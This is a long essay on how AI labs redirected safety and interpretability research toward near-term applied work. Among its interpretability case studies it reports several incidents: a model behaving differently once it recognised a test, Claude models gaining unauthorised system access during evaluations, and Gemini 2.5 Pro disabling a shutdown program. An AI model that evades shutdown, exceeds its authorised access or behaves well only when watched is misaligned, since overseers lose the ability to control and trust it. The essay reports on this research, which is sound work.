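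But a merged team has no budget of its own. The commentator aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that Glaese reports to Chen. Chen also ranks the company's projects, so exploratory safety projects now compete with work that will improve the next model. And if the merger is meant to help the company keep up with shorter release cycles, the most useful safety researchers are those who can finish a test before the next release. That is a sensible way to organise applied safety research, but it gives nobody a reason to start a three-year project.

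OpenAI has not really tried the Bell Labs combination of close contact and separate funding. Superalignment had its own name and leaders, but it got its chips through the same quarterly process as other teams, so its failure is poor evidence against separate units. USA Today's website was in much the same position before the newspaper reorganised.

### Crowding out, failure or a lack of time?

Crowding out explains the most about the Superalignment case. Managers refused the team's requests for chips within months of a public promise, while ChatGPT was turning OpenAI into a large business, and Leike blamed the focus on products. But there is no record of where the chips went. They may have gone to serving ChatGPT's users, or to training a larger model that was also useful for research.

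The account also needs to include office politics, which the theory leaves out. If five of Kahn's six sources are right, the team lost ground partly because Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive. Depending on one powerful sponsor leaves a team vulnerable at any company, regardless of what it sells.

There is little sign that the agenda was failing. Its best-known experiment had worked, and Leike moved to Anthropic that same month to continue the research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did suggest a change of mind in their reply to Leike. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more work on models then in development and less on theories about future ones. But Superalignment had also planned to run experiments on existing models, so its work differed from what Altman and Brockman wanted mainly in how long it would take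 to produce useful results.

A shorter planning horizon is a poor explanation for the events of 2023 and 2024. In July 2023, OpenAI already believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it designed the team around a four-year deadline. If its leaders later decided they had even less time, they should have handed over the computing power sooner.

The same explanation fits the events of 2026 much better. By then OpenAI was aiming to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said in the interview that a research organisation normally tries not to care too much about the immediate quality of its models, but that he now felt a lot of urgency about it because better models were about to do much of the research. OpenAI dropped commercial projects as well as speculative ones. It closed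 Sora, whose head was among three executives to announce their departure in April, according to Fortune (2026). Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* reports that it also cancelled a planned social network. A company would make these cuts if it thought time was short, but also if it was short of chips and losing ground to two competitors. Both seem to have been true of OpenAI.

Tworek's case looks most like a competency trap, since OpenAI has years of practice with language models and almost none with his alternative. But the alternative may not have more potential, and Pachocki objected to it on scientific grounds. The dispute will be easier to judge if somebody outside OpenAI gets the approach to work, or spends a lot of money on it and fails.

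### What OpenAI still explores

Some of OpenAI's alignment research still has an uncertain and distant payoff. Pachocki said much of the long-term difficulty lies in generalisation, meaning what values a model falls back on in situations unlike its training. The company's work on how narrow training can turn a model malicious is another example.

OpenAI also studies how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Chiang's summary, the company hides this reasoning from users partly for safety. If users could see it, OpenAI would face pressure to train it to look nice, and the model would learn to leave out whatever people disliked. Monitoring is applied research when it catches a misbehaving model today. Exploratory work could usefully study whether a much more capable model's written reasoning will still reveal its aims, which is an open question.

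Some of the remaining research happens outside OpenAI, through work with the interpretability company Goodfire and potentially through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

None of this shows how much OpenAI spends. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026, on subjects such as protections for teenagers, deceptive influence operations, cybersecurity and the detection of misaligned models. Judging by the titles, all nine are applied work or policy. But companies use such pages for news that customers and regulators want, and usually publish exploratory papers elsewhere.

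OpenAI still intends to build an automated researcher, the central idea of its Superalignment plan. Pachocki wants to use advances in the company's models to speed up AI research, "especially AI alignment". In 2023 OpenAI described the automated researcher as a way to solve alignment, but it now describes it as the goal of its whole research programme, since a machine that can do alignment research could also help build the next model.

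## Interpretability at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a team that hoped to work out in near-complete detail how a neural network produces its answers. Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim during 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and urged other researchers to make the same change. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Unlike OpenAI, which closed its Superalignment team, both labs kept their teams, so an outsider who only counted teams would have missed both changes.

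### A near-complete account of a network

When a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates layer by layer to predict what comes next. Anyone running the model can look up every number, but nobody assigned the numbers meanings. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network look for parts of it that have a meaning, then trace how those parts combine to produce an answer.

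Researchers wanted a near-complete account of a model because a partial one gives much weaker assurance. If they understood nine-tenths of the model, a hidden aim could still be in the other tenth. Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the old hope of understanding a whole model well enough to be sure it contained no deception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

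Most of the numbers inside a network respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, a network that has to store three concepts in two numbers can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. The first number is then nonzero for all three concepts and the second for two, so neither has a meaning on its own. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition.

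A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. It turns the activations x into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

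The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the other term, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. In the example, an autoencoder with three features can learn the three directions and identify any concept that appears alone. If two concepts appear together, it detects both at half their strength. The method therefore works best when few concepts are present at a time.

If each feature in a large model matched one concept, researchers could describe the model in terms of those concepts. They could then trace how the features in one layer produce those in the next, and build up an explanation of the whole model.

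### Anthropic's priorities in January 2024

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) describes a team's work on this plan. The team had trained sparse autoencoders on an eight-layer language model, then on models with billions of parameters. In one of the larger models, it found a feature that responded to the idea of uniqueness in many languages. The team was also looking for superposition in attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. It had begun training networks to predict later activations from earlier ones, which would make a calculation easier to trace.

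The team looked for features that might matter for safety, such as one that responded to violence, but the update describes no work on checking a model before its release.

It does describe an early disappointment with very small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which the team tried to explain before turning to language models. These networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many of the features the team found looked sensible, and often matched a particular way of drawing a digit. But the team saw no clear sign that these were the network's "true features" rather than groups of similar images. To rebuild the activations accurately, the autoencoder needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once. The team found the problem harder than it had expected and moved on without solving it.

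### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. The team improved this score, but nobody could say how good the score had to be or what an improvement meant for safety. Nanda doubts that the team learned much in the first half of the year.

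The team then began testing what the autoencoders could do. The main alternatives were two much simpler tools, linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations that predicts whether a concept is present, and a steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The table combines the team's results with results that Nanda and colleagues cite from other researchers.

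| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Classifying text unlike the training examples | Mostly no more reliable than simpler probes |
| Removing knowledge from a model | Poorly |
| Detecting personal information | Better than the alternatives overall, but worse on English text |
| Making a model less aware that it is in a test | No better than a steering vector |
| Discovering something nobody was looking for | Well |
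| Uncovering an aim that researchers had planted | Useful |

The discoveries made with sparse autoencoders included features that showed whether a model recognised a person or thing. When researchers changed these features, the model would invent facts about people it did not recognise or refuse to answer easy questions about famous people. So Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for exploring a model, but they do not think the tool is useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

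Reverse-engineering had other problems. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, with no sign that the error would disappear. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may partly compensate, which obscures what the first part did. Newer models also reason at length and use other software, so explaining one step leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

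Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some clear structure, which drives the most important parts of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress in understanding the clear structure but very little in understanding the rest. The team is willing to use methods that ignore the messy part or limit the harm it can do. That may be the only realistic choice, but it means giving up the assurance that made a complete account attractive.

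### Better models to study, and a check on self-deception

Disappointment only partly explains the change. Researchers had worried for years that models might behave differently in tests, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples. Newer models do behave differently in tests, and they do other things that matter for safety, such as exploiting flaws in how their training rewards them. Researchers have also become better at planting specific faults in models. A team can now test its methods directly on such problems, whereas in 2023 it might have had to study networks in general and hope the knowledge would prove useful.

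The team also wanted to guard against fooling itself, so it now starts most projects with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. It then picks a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It might score perfectly in a test but miss every carefully planned deception.

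### Claude Sonnet 4.5: from 0 to 8 per cent

Their main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests were measuring how well it could spot a test.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. It recorded the activations for each and subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector:

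v = x(test) − x(real user)

The researchers then reran the alignment tests while subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activations. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

A single pair of prompts did at least as well as years of work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda said in the talk that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. The example also shows that interpretability researchers can fix a failing safety test without knowing much about how the model works.

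The 8 per cent figure depends on what v represents, though. If v also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might cause the behaviour the researchers were trying to reveal. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't believe it happened. They also report that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. To decide which vector gives the most accurate picture, researchers need to know more about what each one changes inside the model.

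### Two weeks to show signs of life

Google DeepMind's team still allows exploratory projects but limits their length. A researcher starts with something likely to matter, such as a real model's deceptive behaviour, and follows their curiosity for a fixed period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. The researcher then looks for a task that would show whether the findings are real and useful. If there isn't one, the team recommends moving on or allowing one more fixed period. Inherently slow research, such as designing new kinds of network, can have longer.

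The effect of the limit depends on when a good idea can start to show results. If it has a one-in-five chance of showing its first sign of success in any week, it has a 36 per cent chance of showing one within two weeks, and 59 per cent with a two-week extension. The team will lose some good ideas but can try many more. An idea that needs two months of preparation before it can show anything has no chance of succeeding in time, even with the extension. A team that applied the limit too strictly could fall into Levinthal and March's failure trap.

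Nanda and colleagues describe a project that their own rule might have stopped. Christina Lu, working with Lindsey, led a project that began with a vague question about what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then ask the practical question of whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have failed if it had started from a proxy task.

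The Sonnet 4.5 work began out of curiosity too, when somebody wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can work well under looser rules because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. Google DeepMind also has early access to its own models, so on that reasoning it could probably work well under looser rules than most teams.

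They accept that the limit may sacrifice breakthroughs for quick wins, and they disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They argue that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so one more researcher would do more good on practical problems. Because this argument depends on what the rest of the field is doing, it would stop applying if enough people followed the advice.

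The team also denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. People outside the large labs, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Stephen Casper of MIT, had argued for a similar approach, which is better evidence for the denial than the team's own word. But researchers can be sincere and still be influenced by their surroundings. For example, one reason the team gives for preferring simple methods is that nobody will use a very complicated technique in a commercial system.

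### Anthropic's shift in December 2026

Lindsey's announcement gives a more explicit timeframe. The team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how a model thinks.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. If models do more of their reasoning only in their activations, monitors will have to read the activations.

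The company also has real incidents to explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

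The team also has a promising new tool, an autoencoder that describes a model's activations in ordinary text instead of a list of features (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the model turns activations into a written description. A second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. AI agents with access to the method were also better than those without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

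A natural language autoencoder does not explain a mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that users can't tell which part of the activations led to a given statement, and that the autoencoder may describe things that aren't there. Lindsey writes that the team's tools for reading activations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, though Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its models.

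In January 2024, the team judged a method by whether features were real parts of the network. It now asks more often whether a method helps someone find or explain bad behaviour, though it has continued the older research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May covers a study of which features will change a model's behaviour, and the June edition presents a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

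Lindsey also says that the team will continue basic science on how models think and generalise. The team publishes this kind of work on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In October 2025 it published evidence that models can observe some of their own internal states, and a study of the geometry a model uses to count. An outsider can't tell how much time the team will spend on such work.

### Ngo's objection and the replies

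In a comment on the announcement, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's change. He argued that open-ended curiosity often leads to important discoveries, and that asking researchers to show how their work will have an impact steers them away from these. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. They might never have started if they had considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years, roughly the period Nanda and colleagues have in mind.

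Ngo also worried that AI safety researchers were forgetting what a fundamental advance would look like. Ngo distinguished three kinds of work: science that might reveal something basic about intelligence, engineering that makes models somewhat safer, and work that mainly persuades politicians. Ngo thought the new approach aimed at engineering, whereas reverse-engineering had aimed at science, and that it might drift into producing evidence for politicians and company leaders.

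Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Shah listed several kinds of engineering that could determine whether a catastrophe happens, including monitoring written reasoning and controlling untrusted models. Nanda largely agreed, and thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk but didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. A fundamental change of approach might reduce the risk further, or might waste a great deal of time.

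Their disagreement came down to whether ordinary safety engineering helps on average. Ngo thought it could easily do harm, and that researchers should prefer work with more robust benefits, such as mechanistic interpretability and the mathematical study of agents. Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's view that catastrophe is less likely than not. If the outcome is uncertain, many modest improvements should each shift the odds a little. Engineering would be nearly useless only if the outcome were almost settled, or if people couldn't tell an improvement from a mistake.

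Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that made safety research necessary. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, but that the field had set this goal aside for results that were easier to measure. If Ngo is right about that history, interpretability researchers may now be making the same shift.

The history of the transistor partly supports each side. Mervin Kelly could say in advance why a solid amplifier would be useful, which would have satisfied Nanda and colleagues. But their time limit could have ended the project when Shockley's first design failed.

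The Hughes Institute's biologists are better evidence because they had a comparison group. Their success suggests that a lab should give some researchers years to follow an idea. It does not show that every researcher should have that freedom, or that reverse-engineering is the right idea to follow.

### Do simple comparisons select against understanding?

Google DeepMind's team tries the easiest methods first. It investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown program to finish a set of mathematics problems, even after being instructed to let people shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

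This was a sensible way to investigate one incident, but it has a drawback as a rule for choosing research. Looking inside a model takes more work than changing a prompt. If labs continue only the methods that beat prompting on a practical task, they may drop the research that explains the most. They could abandon a study that reveals how a model represents its goals because a crude method does better on every available test, and continue one that improves a test score without explaining anything about the model.

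The comparison may also favour methods that people have practised more. Millions of people write prompts, and every lab trains its models to respond well to them. A new way of tracing a network's calculations may have had a few dozen users. Levitt and March saw this problem in judging an unpractised method by its results.

Sparse autoencoders are a poor example of that problem, however. Interpretability researchers had practised with them for years, yet on Sonnet 4.5 the autoencoders did no better than a steering vector made from two prompts. An ordinary competency trap would have kept Google DeepMind's team working on sparse autoencoders because it was good at them, but the team avoided that trap by testing them against something simpler.

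Nanda and colleagues reply to the general objection by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly. The search for a planted aim in Anthropic's auditing study was one such test. Another is to ask a team that claims to understand a mechanism to predict what will happen when it changes part of the network. These are good tests, and they would justify some research that fails to improve a product, but they still favour explanations that lead to a prediction soon.

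A more serious difficulty is that simple methods may stop working. One commenter on the announcement described prefilling, a trick in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, perhaps "My secret plan is", and let the model finish. The commenter expected smarter models to learn to recognise it. Researchers could tell a model about the trick, or train it to know about it, and then compare the methods again to find out now which ones will last. Nanda was open to specific experiments of this kind but preferred to study real behaviour in real models where possible.

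Events at Anthropic support the commenter. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team could recommend reading a model's written reasoning because it took little effort and worked surprisingly well. By the end of 2026, Lindsey was citing that method's decline as a reason to invest in reading activations. A team that had kept only the best tools of 2025 would have been poorly prepared for this decline.

### Three explanations for the changes

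The evidence that a failing agenda caused the change is strongest at Google DeepMind. Its team published negative results for sparse autoencoders in March 2025, eight months before it announced the wider change. Anthropic had reported doubts as early as January 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021 and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

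But sparse autoencoders are only one way to seek a complete account, and researchers elsewhere are still pursuing one. *Reverse engineering*, a section of Arb Research's review of the field, estimates that this work occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 people full-time. It names researchers at universities, nonprofits and frontier labs. Goodfire employs Nick Cammarata, whose interpretability work interested Sam Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The results are a stronger reason to drop sparse autoencoders as the main approach than to give up reverse-engineering.

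The two labs' decisions were also not independent judgements. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's announcement, which used Lindsey's work as its main example. Lindsey and Nanda had both contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Teams in close contact can agree too soon, as members of an organization do in March's model.

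A shorter planning horizon explains more at Anthropic. An 18-month limit rules out most exploratory research, much as a firm in the worked example should keep to the familiar approach if it won't last until the thirteenth period. Lindsey's concern about monitoring is a specific reason for urgency, tied to a date, and the team shifted its effort to applied safety research, as we would expect with a shorter horizon. But it kept some slow research, apparently as a hedge against being wrong about how much time it had.

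Google DeepMind's team thinks very powerful AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it prefers work that pays off by then. But it says this timeline was not decisive. It would want frequent tests even if such AI were 20 years away, because it believes that long-term progress usually comes in short steps. The examples of the transistor and the Hughes biologists at least partly challenge this general view of how science works.

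Crowding out has the least direct evidence. No public record shows either lab moving interpretability researchers or computing power to product work. Competition may still have influenced the labs' choices. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton also thinks that AI agents smarter than any person may exist within a couple of years, so this testimony also supports lack of time as an explanation.

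Commercial success can also crowd out exploratory research by creating urgent safety work. A lab that releases powerful models several times a year has to audit each one and explain whatever goes wrong. Interpretability researchers are among the few people who can help, and the work is worth doing. If their number doesn't grow as fast as the demand for this work, they will have less time for long-term research, even if nobody decides to cut it. Lindsey's account of a growing need for investigations fits this description.

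### Evidence that could reveal a trap

Researchers could compare reverse-engineering with simpler methods on models designed to defeat the simpler methods. Such a model might know about prefilling, recognise most tests and keep an aim that researchers had planted out of its written reasoning. If reverse-engineering still revealed the aim, the case for abandoning the research would be much weaker. If every approach based on mechanisms also failed, the labs' decision would look sound.

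If a university group explained a medium-sized model well enough to predict failures that nobody had seen, a lab that had left the subject for sound reasons, given the evidence in 2025, should return to it. If the lab refused because its staff were now much better at steering vectors and audits, it would be in a competency trap. Failure at universities would be weaker evidence than success, since few of them can study the largest models.

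Labs could make this easier to judge by saying in advance what result would change their minds, and by keeping a few people who could act on it. Nanda and colleagues have done part of this by saying they would welcome a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it verifiably did better on an important task. They have not said how much better it would have to be, or who at Google DeepMind would still have the skills to develop it.

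Anthropic's new programme has a deadline of June 2028, 18 months after its announcement. By then the team should be able to name dangerous behaviour that its activation monitors caught and that methods using fewer resources missed, or a change in training that resulted from one of its investigations. If it can't, the applied work will have failed the kind of practical test that counted against sparse autoencoders.

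## Research that moved outside the large labs

When a company stops backing a line of research, the researchers can sometimes continue it elsewhere. Meta's AI laboratory, FAIR, lost a biology team and then its founder this way. FAIR did little safety research, so its history is evidence about exploratory AI research in general.

### FAIR, a research laboratory inside a product company

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded FAIR in December 2013. It hired Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who had once worked at Bell Labs, to run the laboratory while keeping a professorship at New York University. FAIR's researchers largely chose their own projects and published what they found, and a separate engineering group applied their methods to Facebook's products. This gave FAIR's research a path into products that PARC's lacked. But like PARC, FAIR depended on executives who could withdraw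 their support in any year.

Meta funded its research lab FAIR for about nine years before ChatGPT appeared, and the lab produced a great deal, including PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers now use to build neural networks. In February 2023, FAIR released a language model called LLaMA, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a separate group to build generative AI products. Meta told FAIR to work more closely with the company's product teams, and the new group took over later versions of Llama.

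Meta also disbanded a team of about a dozen FAIR scientists who had used a language model to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins. Several of them founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million and used its next model to design a working fluorescent protein quite unlike any known one. The team joined the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy that Zuckerberg runs with Priscilla Chan, in November 2025.

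Meta's protein research team was getting results when the company cut it while moving money into commercial AI. The same people then did well with the same agenda elsewhere, which makes this unusually good evidence of commercial work crowding out exploratory research. Meta may still have made a sensible choice, since a social media company has no obvious way to make money from proteins.

The larger cuts came in 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed many of its users. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in October the company cut about 600 of the division's jobs, from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. It spared the new group building its next large models. In November LeCun announced plans to leave and start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It works on world models, which learn to predict how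 a physical scene will change and use the predictions to plan. FAIR entered 2026 as a smaller unit of Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Rob Fergus, who had helped LeCun start FAIR.

The competency trap explains little of Meta's shift. A trapped firm stays with what it has practised, whereas Meta moved resources away from research it was good at and into language models, where it was behind. As Levinthal and March would expect, Meta was copying its rivals, whose success made the alternatives look unattractive. Its advertising business could have paid for both kinds of research throughout. LeCun had argued for years that language models would not reach human-level intelligence, but Meta's managers also had a scientific reason to choose them, because world models had produced nothing that could compete.

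### Safe Superintelligence, a company without products

Ilya Sutskever tried to remove the pressure altogether. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple. The founders called a safe superintelligence their mission, name and entire product roadmap, as Hetzner (2024) reported.

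By mid-November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). One of SSI's investors had said a model would arrive in August, but none did. FutureSearch puts the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 3 per cent, and the chance that nothing will have appeared by the end of 2028 at 40 per cent.

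Investors have been very patient with SSI. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The article cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before July 2026, though FutureSearch puts the sum raised at about $8 billion. Nvidia added a "substantial" investment that July. Neither company disclosed the amount, but press reports put it at $5 billion. SSI has just over 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so even without Nvidia's money it had raised well over $100 million per employee.

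Nvidia's investment is meant to give SSI ten times as much computing power within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," SSI wrote, as quoted in Dina (2026), *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. If scaling means concentrating on the idea that has worked best so far, SSI is starting to move from exploration to exploitation before it has sold anything.

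SSI may also be softening its original plan. In November 2025 Sutskever said that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would probably release its work gradually. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and that Nvidia will probably recover its investment through SSI's purchases of its chips. SSI has no customers to distract its researchers, but investors who have put in billions can exert as much pressure as customers would.

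SSI's secrecy also limits what it can contribute. PARC's inventions at least reached the public through other companies, and FAIR published its research, but nobody outside SSI can use its work or even tell how much of it concerns safety. If its approach fails, other researchers may never learn why and could spend years repeating it.

### Goodfire and Cammarata's essay

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and had customers early on. Its researchers are among those still trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reports that by February 2026 large businesses were using the company's tools and it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Developers now choose training data, train the model and find out afterwards what it has learned. Goodfire wants to let them look inside the model during training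 and correct what it is learning.

Its best-known research is a 26,000-word essay that Nick Cammarata published in October 2026. Cammarata had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. Researchers later largely gave up on reading neurons directly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they usually attributed to superposition.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model with a famous neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

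He also retrained InceptionV1 using later improvements in network design, with the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition account were right, the smallest networks would have mixed unrelated concepts the most, because they had the least room to represent them separately. Instead, their neurons stood for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

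Cammarata reports something similar in language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90 per cent of the neuron responses had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He thinks many neurons that look mixed started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

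Other researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it should change the general view of the field.

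Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label describes what makes a neuron respond, but not what the rest of the network does with the response, just as a list of everyone's job at a company wouldn't explain how it made a particular decision. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, the task is enormous, since a network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs. He also acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak a response one counts and on how similar two jobs must be to count as one, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

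If he is right, interpretability researchers made the mistake that Denrell and Le Mens describe. The researchers underrated a method after poor results with weak tools and a badly designed model, and then mostly stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected them. But Goodfire's business depends on the idea that people can read neural networks, so it gains if others believe the essay. Cammarata and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on modern language models. The most useful results would show that someone can predict a model's behaviour from its neurons' labels and connections before running it.

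### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026 and its staff struggled to work out why. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic had backed. They discussed a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

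On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would place researchers inside the company: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment.

OpenAI describes all four as assessors, but their jobs differ. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will publish two reports on whether models might secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The comparison to contract work seems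 fair given these terms, and most of the work will be applied safety research.

### Grants for work that labs may neglect

Public and philanthropic funders can pay for research that no customer wants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026.

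Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Even if the whole £27 million had gone to the first 60 projects, they would have received an average of £450,000 each, enough to fund a small team for a year or two. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, or about £83,000 per project if divided equally. If an hour on a leading AI chip costs £2.50, each project could run nearly four chips for a year. That is plenty for mathematical research and enough for experiments on small models, but far too little to train anything like a frontier model.

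The programme supports some neglected ideas. It invites proposals from fields such as complexity theory and economics, which have little bearing on near-term chatbot development. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as a safety method while at OpenAI, is now the institute's chief scientist, and its researchers study debate among other approaches.

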